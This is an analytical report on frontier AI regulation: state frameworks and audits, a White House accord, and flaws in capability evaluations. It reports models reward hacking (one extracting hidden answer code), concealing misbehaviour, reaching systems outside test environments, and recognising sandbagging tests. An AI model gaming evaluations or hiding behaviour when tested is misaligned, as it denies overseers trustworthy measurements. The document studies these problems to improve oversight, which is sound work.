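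Most of these match the elements METR found in existing company policies. But a framework does not have to cover two subjects from METR's table: how the company will elicit a model's full abilities, and under what conditions it would halt development or deployment.

For the topics that do appear, the developer has to describe its approach, but the approach can be weak. A company that wrote "we decide case by case whether to involve outside evaluators" would have addressed the topic of third parties. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is stricter because it requires a description "in detail". One vague sentence would hardly meet that requirement, but a company could still describe an inadequate threshold in detail.

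The law may limit how high a company can set its thresholds, because they must be ones the company uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it. An attorney general could argue that a threshold does not serve this purpose if it is so high that no dangerous model would ever reach it. That argument would help only in extreme cases, and no one could rely on it until a court accepted it.

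The clause on standards does not fill the gap, because none of the laws names a standard or requires a company to adopt one. Even if they did, the existing ISO and European standards set no thresholds for frontier models. A company could probably comply by writing that it reads ISO 31000 and NIST guidance every year and adopts what it finds useful. "Industry-consensus" practice has the same weakness as "best practice" in the EU Code, because the companies largely set it themselves.

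The clause could matter more if a demanding standard for frontier AI appeared. Every large developer would then have to explain publicly how it dealt with the standard. A developer that promised to follow the standard would be legally bound to do so, at least until it changed its framework.

The laws come closer to a reporting standard. SB 53's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because companies' voluntary disclosures were inconsistent and insufficient. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable. But the laws do not specify what a summary must contain. If a model retrieved eight files from the practice networks, its developer could report the score without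 mentioning that the harness allowed only one attempt. Developers may also redact information to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, if they explain the redaction as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

### Weak promises and broken promises

A large developer breaks these laws if it fails to publish a required document, omits a required topic, hides an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Having a weak framework is not a violation, so a company's legal obligations depend largely on what it has chosen to promise, as two invented developers illustrate.

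Alder has a strict framework. Before every release, it requires the company to run the test on the fifty practice networks with ten attempts at each, have an outside evaluator repeat the test, and add safeguards if the model retrieves twenty files or more. Birch's framework commits it to "test for cyber capabilities where appropriate and consider the results alongside other relevant factors". Both companies then release a model.

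| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Files retrieved | 12, with ten attempts per network | 31, with one attempt per network |
| What the company did | Released the model nine days before the outside evaluator finished | Held a meeting about the result and released the model without new safeguards |
| Did it follow its framework? | No | Yes |
| Position under SB 53 | In violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million | Probably compliant |

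On this evidence, Birch's model is more dangerous than Alder's, but only Alder has broken the law. If Alder made the same mistake at its next two releases, and a court treated all three as separate violations, its maximum penalty would total $3 million in California and $7 million in New York or Illinois ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the next two).

Birch still has some legal exposure. It must summarise its test results when it releases the model, so the public may learn about the 31 files. Claiming that the model posed no serious cyber risk would violate the law unless Birch could show that the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. In New York, its single sentence on testing might not be detailed enough. None of these obligations would require Birch to add safeguards.

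A cautious lawyer would advise Alder to write more like Birch, and the laws make that easy. A developer can change its framework at any time, but must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Nobody has to accept the justification. The laws also do not specify whether a company must follow the old version until it publishes the new one.

Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late in 2024 and then adopted a longer interval between evaluations. Under SB 53, the delay could have been a violation, while the longer interval would have required only a published explanation. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a court could treat a three-day delay leniently. Even so, a developer that publishes exact dates and numbers gives an attorney general more to use against it than one that publishes general intentions.

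The rule does improve on what came before. A company that ignored its framework used to risk only embarrassment, but now it risks a lawsuit by the state. Releasing a frontier model without any account of its risk assessments, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now violate SB 53 whatever the company's framework promised. A company that weakens its promises also has to do so in public and give reasons, which neither xAI nor Google DeepMind did when they softened theirs. Customers, employees and public graders can then judge the change for themselves.

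The penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large, and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Under the EU's AI Act, the second company could be fined up to 3% of its revenue, or $1.5 billion. A lawsuit might still harm an American developer's reputation more than its finances.

An attorney general first has to find out that a company has departed from its framework. In Alder's case, only a few employees and the evaluator might know that the second test came late. California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks if they report a violation, and require large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The amended New York act has no such section, but its new office can write rules to implement the law and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements.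 The office might use that power to define what "in detail" means, but the act does not explicitly let it decide how much risk a framework may allow.

### What the Illinois auditor will check

From 2028, large developers in Illinois will have to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The audits partly solve the detection problem, since an auditor with access to Alder's records should notice the nine days.

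The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois SB 315) bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. The company must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but can require the auditor to read the material on company premises and take no notes away.

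The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend better ways of ensuring compliance. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask to see the report, but the company may redact their copy too.

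The audit checks only compliance with the duties in the law, and the law does not address whether a model that retrieves 31 files should have been on the market. The auditor would report Alder's late test as a deviation and could find that Birch had substantially complied. The assessment of internal controls gives the auditor some room to criticise Birch, for example if the person who approved the release also ran the product team.

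Illinois also does not specify how thorough an audit must be. Auditors have to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase familiar from financial auditing, but the law names no standard written for AI. One auditor might rerun some of the company's evaluations while another only checks that the company kept records of them. Researchers have proposed defined levels of audit, but Illinois has not adopted any. A company that skips the audit violates the law, but a critical report leads to a penalty only if it reveals a breach that the attorney general decides to pursue.

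Illinois has also limited how far a federal law could replace its own. A developer may comply with a federal rule instead if the state has recognised that rule as equivalent, which it can do only if the rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

### California decides who may audit

California has regulated AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire one. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. An earlier version from March 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, gave a central role to the state's Government Operations Agency.

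The same agency runs the scheme in SB 813. By 1 January 2028, it must write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. It must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending them. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on the criteria.

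The state will therefore write the criteria for auditors, while the auditors propose the tests. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant submits the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use. Two designated organisations could test the same model with different harnesses and reach opposite conclusions, even if both followed the methods they had submitted. The agency could make this less likely by rejecting applicants with poor methods, but the law does not require it to choose one method over another.

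An earlier draft went further. It would have had a seven-member state commission write two kinds of standard for AI systems themselves, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2026 analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)*. A "minimum compliance standard" would have tested whether a system met state law. An "advanced safety standard" would have covered, among other things, whether the system's level of risk was appropriate given its uses and likely harms. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. The enacted version contains neither the commission nor the two standards.

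The loss of the minimum standard may matter less than it seems for frontier models, because the standard would have measured compliance with existing law, and SB 53 doesn't set a required level of safety. The advanced standard would have been the real change, because a public body would have had to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Under the law as enacted, no developer has to hire a verification organisation, and failing to meet a standard does not in itself create liability. A company might still want an audit, because if someone sues it over harm from its model, the court can treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. There are practical reasons for going slowly on audit requirements. When AB 1405 was before the Assembly in 2025, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, wrote that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were expensive, according to the California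 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*.

At least one developer has asked for more than these laws require. The committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an authority modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks. The authority could block or reverse a release that failed "high standards of safety", which someone would still have to write. Under Anthropic's accompanying proposal, independent evaluators would publish their view of a developer's risk report, including whether they disagreed with its estimate of the risk. These evaluators could criticise Birch on the substance, which an Illinois auditor is not asked to do.

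### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases of their models reaching systems outside their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The commitments are one page long and consist of four layers of control.

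| Layer | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | Monitors models in training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
| 2 | An internal team | Checks that these controls work as intended and that someone fixes the problems found |
| 3 | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
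| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Oversees the reports from the other layers and ensures that someone fixes the problems |

The accord goes further than most of the state laws on outside audits and board committees. Only Illinois requires an outside audit, starting in 2028, and none of the three states requires a board committee. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

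According to National Law Review, the accord does not specify what an auditor must test, who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, or whether anyone outside the company will see the report. It names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no penalty. It also gives the board committee no instructions on what to do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

The phrase "as intended" also creates the difficulty that Alder and Birch illustrated. To apply it, an auditor needs to know what the company intended. If Birch's only control is a meeting about the test results, an auditor could confirm that the meeting took place and conclude that the control worked as intended.

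### The case for a light approach

Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The National Law Review presents a more developed argument for flexibility, which is that the companies understand their systems better than regulators do and the technology changes quickly. A rule that prescribed each technical safeguard could soon be obsolete, while a duty to have effective controls and let qualified outsiders test them would last. Banks and listed companies already work this way, with management, internal testers, outside auditors and the board each checking the layer before. The accord might also be a step toward legislation, since it says that turning its measures into law may make sense "over time".

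The California legislature made a related argument for SB 53. It found a need to track the frontier and alert the public to serious risks without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. On this view, states should first collect frameworks, test summaries and incident reports, and can set requirements once they know more. SB 53 also directs a state department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year.

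Critics of the accord object that companies under commercial pressure may break a promise that carries no penalty. A company that hires and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and if it keeps the report private, the public has to take the company's word for the result. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in 2023, and models have since become much more powerful and their risks greater.

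The risk of obsolescence is a good reason to keep test scores and sample sizes out of an agreement like this one, but a poor reason to omit rules on auditors' independence, publication and the handling of bad findings, which do not go out of date when models improve. Illinois legislated on independence and publication without prescribing any technical method. A rule requiring auditors to send serious findings to a public authority would be equally durable.

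The first month brought few signs of follow-up. On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, under four officials including the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. The Force is to consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others, and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Crowell & Moring, writing on 26 October, mention no standard from the signatories' meetings and no instruction to the Force to write one.

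The meetings also carry a legal risk, because competitors that agree on common rules can face antitrust claims. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. A government body that convened the meetings or wrote the standards might reduce that risk, but the accord does not provide for one.

If the companies agree on a standard, state law could give it more force than the accord does. A "consensus" practice among the leading developers would fall under the first of the ten topics, so each developer would have to explain in its framework how it had incorporated the practice. A developer that promised to follow the practice but didn't could face a penalty. Congress could go further with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that, according to Crowell & Moring, would cover risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation.

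## Evaluation scores that depend on unsettled rules

A capability threshold is only as useful as the test score compared with it. The state laws, the EU Code and the White House accord let the company or its evaluators make most of the choices that affect that score, including how to count cheating, how much computing power to allow and how many times to run the test. In one case from June 2026, one of these choices changed a model's result by a factor of more than twenty.

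### One model, three time horizons

The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR was measuring its "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, not how long the model takes.

To find a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. That 50% is an average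 across tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A model can also raise its score by cheating, which researchers also call reward hacking. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) describes one task where the model extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

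| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows why the choice of rule changes the result so much. A model attempts ten tasks that would each take an expert 16 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, so its 50% horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. If the testers discard the four cheating attempts, the model has solved three of the remaining six, and its horizon is about 16 hours.

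Each rule has some justification. Counting cheating as failure credits the model only with work it did properly, but a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, although skill at finding flaws in software is itself relevant to cyber risk. Discarding the attempts avoids counting them either way, but if a model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve, the remaining attempts will make it look more capable than it is.

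METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and both larger estimates exceed that limit. Discarding the cheating attempts also left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The interval for that estimate therefore runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. The standard figure has a narrower interval, but it depends on METR having caught the cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as a success. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

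If a safety framework had set a threshold at 40 hours, a full working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it under the standard rule and above it under the other two. METR had to base its conclusion about risk on other evidence. Benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, so METR believed that it did not meet OpenAI's "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That is a reasonable judgment, but another expert could weigh the same evidence differently. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report. METR wrote that their review had not changed its conclusions, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

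The same problem had arisen on a smaller scale with GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, a news article labelled as AI-generated, reports that the model's horizon was 5.7 hours under METR's standard rule and 13 hours if exploits counted as successes. If these figures are right, the choice of rule roughly doubled GPT-5.4's horizon but multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's by at least 24. The rule matters more for a model that cheats more, though two models are too few to show a trend.

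Better tasks can remove some opportunities to cheat. When METR released the current version of its test in January, it changed or dropped tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to reward-hack (METR, 2026). It also increased from 14 to 31 the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol was still finding shortcuts five months later.

### How much computing power to allow

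Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task because each one costs money, and this cap can determine the result.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran models with a wide range of token budgets for the paper *More compute, more capability*. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two sets of software engineering tasks by about 25%. In cybersecurity, AISI estimated that the best models could complete tasks roughly two hours long 80% of the time when given 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million tokens, that length rose to 14 hours.

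AISI explains that longer tasks need more tokens. In its data and METR's, the tokens needed to solve a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which matter most for judging whether a model is dangerous. One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped the test at 10 million could truthfully report that its model had failed, but readers would learn little about what the model could do.

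AISI ran an earlier study with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If the gains follow this pattern, the model would score about 17.5% with 10 million tokens and reach 20% with about 14 million. If the threshold for new safeguards were 20%, the model would need them when tested with 14 million tokens but not with 10 million.

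A low token budget is still useful. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI uses 2.5 million tokens in its main series of cyber results so that it can compare models over time. Without that cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. The budget also affects the trend. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

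Cost is a fairly weak objection to large token budgets. In the study with Irregular, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, and none cost more than $60. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a conference paper, describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, at 50 million tokens per run. At $10 a run, that would cost about $5,350, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Tasks that take a person a week would cost much more, since AISI expects them to need billions of tokens. The same paper found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, but that it was hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. Cheap tests may therefore be enough to rank models but not to rule out a dangerous ability.

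More computing power does not improve scores on every task. On a set of health questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, as in programming. Evaluators could raise the budget until the score stops rising, and AISI is using this idea to define "minimum informative budgets". But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model may stop improving because it has reached a time limit or a cap on the number of steps, rather than the limit of its ability.

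### Tests that mark right answers wrong

A score means little if the test contains errors, even with a generous budget. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard public test of programming ability. Its 500 problems come from real open-source software, and a program marks each solution by running hidden tests. Expert engineers checked every problem in 2024. OpenAI used the benchmark partly to track capabilities under its Preparedness Framework.

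In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One, for example, required a function name that the problem never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the problem had not asked for.

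If nobody could solve those 82 problems fairly, the highest fair score on the benchmark would be about 84% (418 out of 500). The best published score was 80.9%, so the leading models had almost no room left to improve fairly. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in at least one of them the model's written reasoning drew on knowledge of a later version of the software. OpenAI also tested one model each from itself, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce parts of the problems or their official solutions from memory, evidently because this material was in their training data. The scores lacked internal validity as the EU Code defines it.

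OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgment, found that 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) were broken. Experienced engineers who reviewed the same flagged tasks counted 249 (34.1%). The two methods disagreed about at least 49 tasks, which suggests that an instruction to "check the tasks" would need to specify who checks them and how.

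These faults can distort a score in either direction. Overly strict tests make a model look weaker than it is, while tests that check too little let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers judged tests that check too little to be the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, but the best models had scored 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. The first audit could reveal little about undeserved passes because it examined only problems that a model had often failed.

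Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble. FrontierMath consists of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. On 12 June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Backlist's summary of Epoch's posts, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, reports that scores rose across the board but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

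The old version of FrontierMath might not have misled someone choosing between two models, since the better model still scored higher. But a safety framework compares a model with a fixed threshold, so an error that lowers every model's score by ten points could hide that one of them has crossed it.

### Models that recognise a test

Some evaluations measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives users or underperforms on purpose. These have a further weakness, because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

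OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. Apollo looked for signs of awareness in what the model wrote while it worked. It found at least moderate signs in 22.1% of all samples, compared with 17.3% and 11.7% for early versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex, respectively.

In one test, Apollo checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it an incentive to score below 50% on a set of questions. The model answered 99.6% of them correctly anyway, which is an excellent result taken alone. But in 52% of these samples it showed signs of recognising that it was in a test, and it sometimes explicitly called the task a sandbagging or deception evaluation. The incentive apparently prompted this recognition, since the figure was 0% in the control version, which had no such incentive.

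If both figures cover the same samples, and every wrong answer came from the 48% in which the model showed no sign of awareness, it still answered about 99.2% of those correctly (1 − 0.4/48). So the model did not sandbag when it seemed unaware of the test, which is fairly good evidence that awareness does not explain the result. The evidence is not conclusive, because Apollo could count only the awareness that the model put into words, and a model might recognise a test without saying so.

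The rate of awareness also depends on how researchers measure it. The trade outlet Forkast reports that Apollo later found awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% of those from a version of GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure is almost twice the 22.1% in OpenAI's system card, presumably because Apollo used different tests or a different version of the model. The improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol therefore looks modest if the starting point is the card's figure, but large in Apollo's like-for-like comparison.

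A fall in the rate might just mean that a model has learned to stop mentioning the test. METR had a similar worry about GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned a good deal about its test environment and had sometimes concealed misbehaviour. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour, and wrote that it might be more concerned about a future model that showed much less of it.

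### What ten attempts can prove

Even if the tasks were perfect and the model performed at its best, its score could still be wrong, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers need many runs to estimate its true success rate precisely, but they often run long security tests only ten times.

AISI tests whether models can carry out an attack from start to finish on two simulated networks. In results published in 2026, a late version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack on the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and on the second in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10. A company might set its threshold at a 50% success rate and want to know which of these results crosses it.

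A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which covers the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the data. For an observed rate p in n attempts, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval is centred on about 36% and extends about 25 points either way.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Compared with a threshold of 50% |
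|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 2–40% | Below |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% | Cannot tell |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% | Cannot tell |
| 9 of 30 | 30% | 17–48% | Below |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50.2–69% | Just above |

Neither three successes in ten nor six in ten establishes whether the model is above or below the threshold. The two intervals overlap so much that the true rates could be the same. Whether the company must add safeguards therefore depends on how the rules treat uncertainty. If it must add them unless it can show that the rate is below 50%, both results require them. If it must add them only once someone shows that the rate is above 50%, neither does. The second rule also rewards weak testing, because a company that runs fewer attempts is less likely to show that the rate is above 50%.

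To place a result clearly on one side of a 50% threshold, testers need more than about 0.96/(p − 0.5)² attempts, where p is the observed success rate. If the observed rates stayed at 30% and 60%, the first model would need 25 attempts and the second 97. A model that succeeded 55% of the time would need about 385. Because the number needed varies by model, a rule could require testers to continue until the interval excludes the threshold, or else to treat the threshold as crossed.

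OpenAI reports in its system card that GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's simulated networks in 1 of 10 attempts. AISI reports 3 completions in 10 attempts on a network that matches the system card's description. Neither organization explains the difference, which could easily be due to chance. Yet a company could conclude from the first result, but not from the second, that the model was below the 50% threshold.

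Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. When AISI gave GPT-5.5 a set of expert-level security tasks, the model's success rate was 66.7% with one attempt at each task, and 90.5% if one success in five attempts was enough. The choice between these rules would determine whether the model met an 80% threshold. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials, so even an unreliable model will often pass. This rule makes sense if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but is misleading if the first failed attempt would alert the defenders.

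Running more attempts does not make up for having too few tasks. A hundred attempts at one simulated network would give a precise success rate for that network but little information about others. AISI's longest cyber horizons are based on only six tasks of eight hours or more. In its main series of shorter security tasks, AISI averaged ten runs per task for older models and five for newer ones. Evaluators need to account for variation between tasks as well as between attempts, and NIST has proposed statistical models for doing so.

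### What a minimum would have to settle

The company with fifty practice networks and a threshold of twenty files could face several of these choices at once. Suppose its model retrieves 24 files, but gets six of them through a flaw in the test software rather than by breaking into a network. The model scores 24 if those six count as successes, and 18, below the threshold, if they count as failures. If the company discards them, the model has retrieved 18 of 44 files, or 41%, just above the 40% needed to meet the original threshold. A company that chose its rule after seeing these numbers could decide whether its model crossed the threshold.

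A minimum standard would therefore need a rule for scoring cheating that is set before the test begins. The rule could count cheating as failure, as METR does, but that favours the developer when the test is meant to show whether a model is dangerous. A more cautious rule would require testers to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. If they lacked time, they could report the score under all three treatments of cheating, and the company would have to act on the highest score within the test's reliable range. Someone would also need to look for cheating, which METR does with automated searches and several human reviewers. Its evaluations take at least one or two weeks.

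The budget could depend on the threat rather than be a fixed number of tokens. If the company is worried about a criminal group that could spend $10,000 on an attack, a test that stops each attempt after $10 does not address that worry. Testers could raise the budget until the score levels off or until they reach the amount the attacker could afford. The company could not cite the model's failure at a lower budget as evidence of safety. This rule would be more specific than the EU Code, which doesn't say how to calculate a budget. It would also require the company to say how much it thinks an attacker would spend, which outsiders could then dispute.

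To settle the number of runs, the standard would need to specify how certain a result must be and who bears the burden of proof when a result is uncertain. To catch faulty tasks, it could require independent experts to check a random sample of both successes and failures, because checking only failures would miss undeserved passes. It would then have to say how many faulty tasks make a test unusable. A test with 5% faulty tasks may be good enough when the model's score is far from the threshold but useless when the score is two points away.

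A model's awareness that it is being tested is the hardest to write into a rule. A standard could require a control version of each behavioural test, as Apollo used, and a separate score for the samples in which the model showed no sign of awareness. But nobody has established how much awareness is too much, or how to detect it in a model that does not mention it. Until researchers can do that, a minimum standard might require companies to treat good behaviour as inconclusive when the model often recognises the test, and to support it with evidence of how the model behaves in actual use.

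Disclosure rules, such as those OpenAI has proposed for reporting evaluations, would let readers see which choices a company made. The company could still choose a small budget, ten attempts and a favourable treatment of cheating, and then release the model based on the result.

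## Guidance from NIST and the international network of institutes

Government scientists have started to advise AI testers. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on running benchmarks, calculating the uncertainty in a score and handling models that act outside their tests. An international network of government institutes has written guidance for third-party evaluators. Both sets of guidance can improve tests, but they are voluntary, and neither sets a score at which a developer must act.

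NIST's guidance has some indirect legal weight, because the three state laws require developers to describe how they incorporate national standards. Most of it comes from a centre within NIST that began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order had recently told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

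### Two drafts, on misuse and on benchmarks

NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) describes the older draft, NIST AI 800-1, as best practices for developers to manage the risk that people will deliberately use their models to cause harm. NIST took comments on a second version until 15 March 2025. The draft only partly overlaps with a company's safety framework, because it doesn't cover a model that escapes its developer's control without anyone misusing it.

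NIST AI 800-2, released as a draft on 30 January 2026, covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which a model is given a fixed set of tasks and software marks the results. A test on the fifty practice networks would count as one if a program checked whether the model had retrieved each file. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, though people who read test reports, such as buyers, could also benefit. The draft has three stages.

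| Stage | Practices | What they could mean for the practice networks |
|---|---|---|
| Set objectives and choose benchmarks | Define the objective; select benchmarks that meet it | Decide whether the test is to compare models or to detect a dangerous one, and explain why retrieving files indicates skill at real attacks |
| Implement and run the test | Design the protocol; write the code; run the test and track results; debug | Choose and record the harness, the number of attempts and the scoring, then check whether the model found files through a flaw in the software |
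| Analyse and report | Analyse the statistics; share details and data; qualify the claims | Give the uncertainty in the score, publish the settings, and state that nobody was defending the networks |

NIST calls these "preliminary best practices" and accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. It recommends them particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

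A company that follows the draft still makes most of the decisions that affect its score. For instance, the draft treats the number of attempts at each task mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. A company could attempt each practice network once, tell readers that it had done so, and still be following the guidance.

Comments on the initial draft closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. In July, the international network's guidance still linked to the initial draft. NIST also has a way to turn guidance into formal standards. It runs a consortium of companies and other organisations, and one of the consortium's task groups writes "zero drafts" of testing standards to submit to private standards bodies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*.

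### Accuracy and reliability

CAISI did not plan to publish the comments it received, but some commenters released their own. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argued that the draft focuses on how often a model succeeds and neglects how reliably it behaves. The researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs.

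They divide reliability into four properties, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. Consistency means an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness means it copes when conditions change, for example when someone rewords an instruction. Predictability means it can recognise when it is likely to fail. Safety concerns how much harm its failures do. An accuracy score would count returning a file in the wrong format and deleting a company's database equally as failures.

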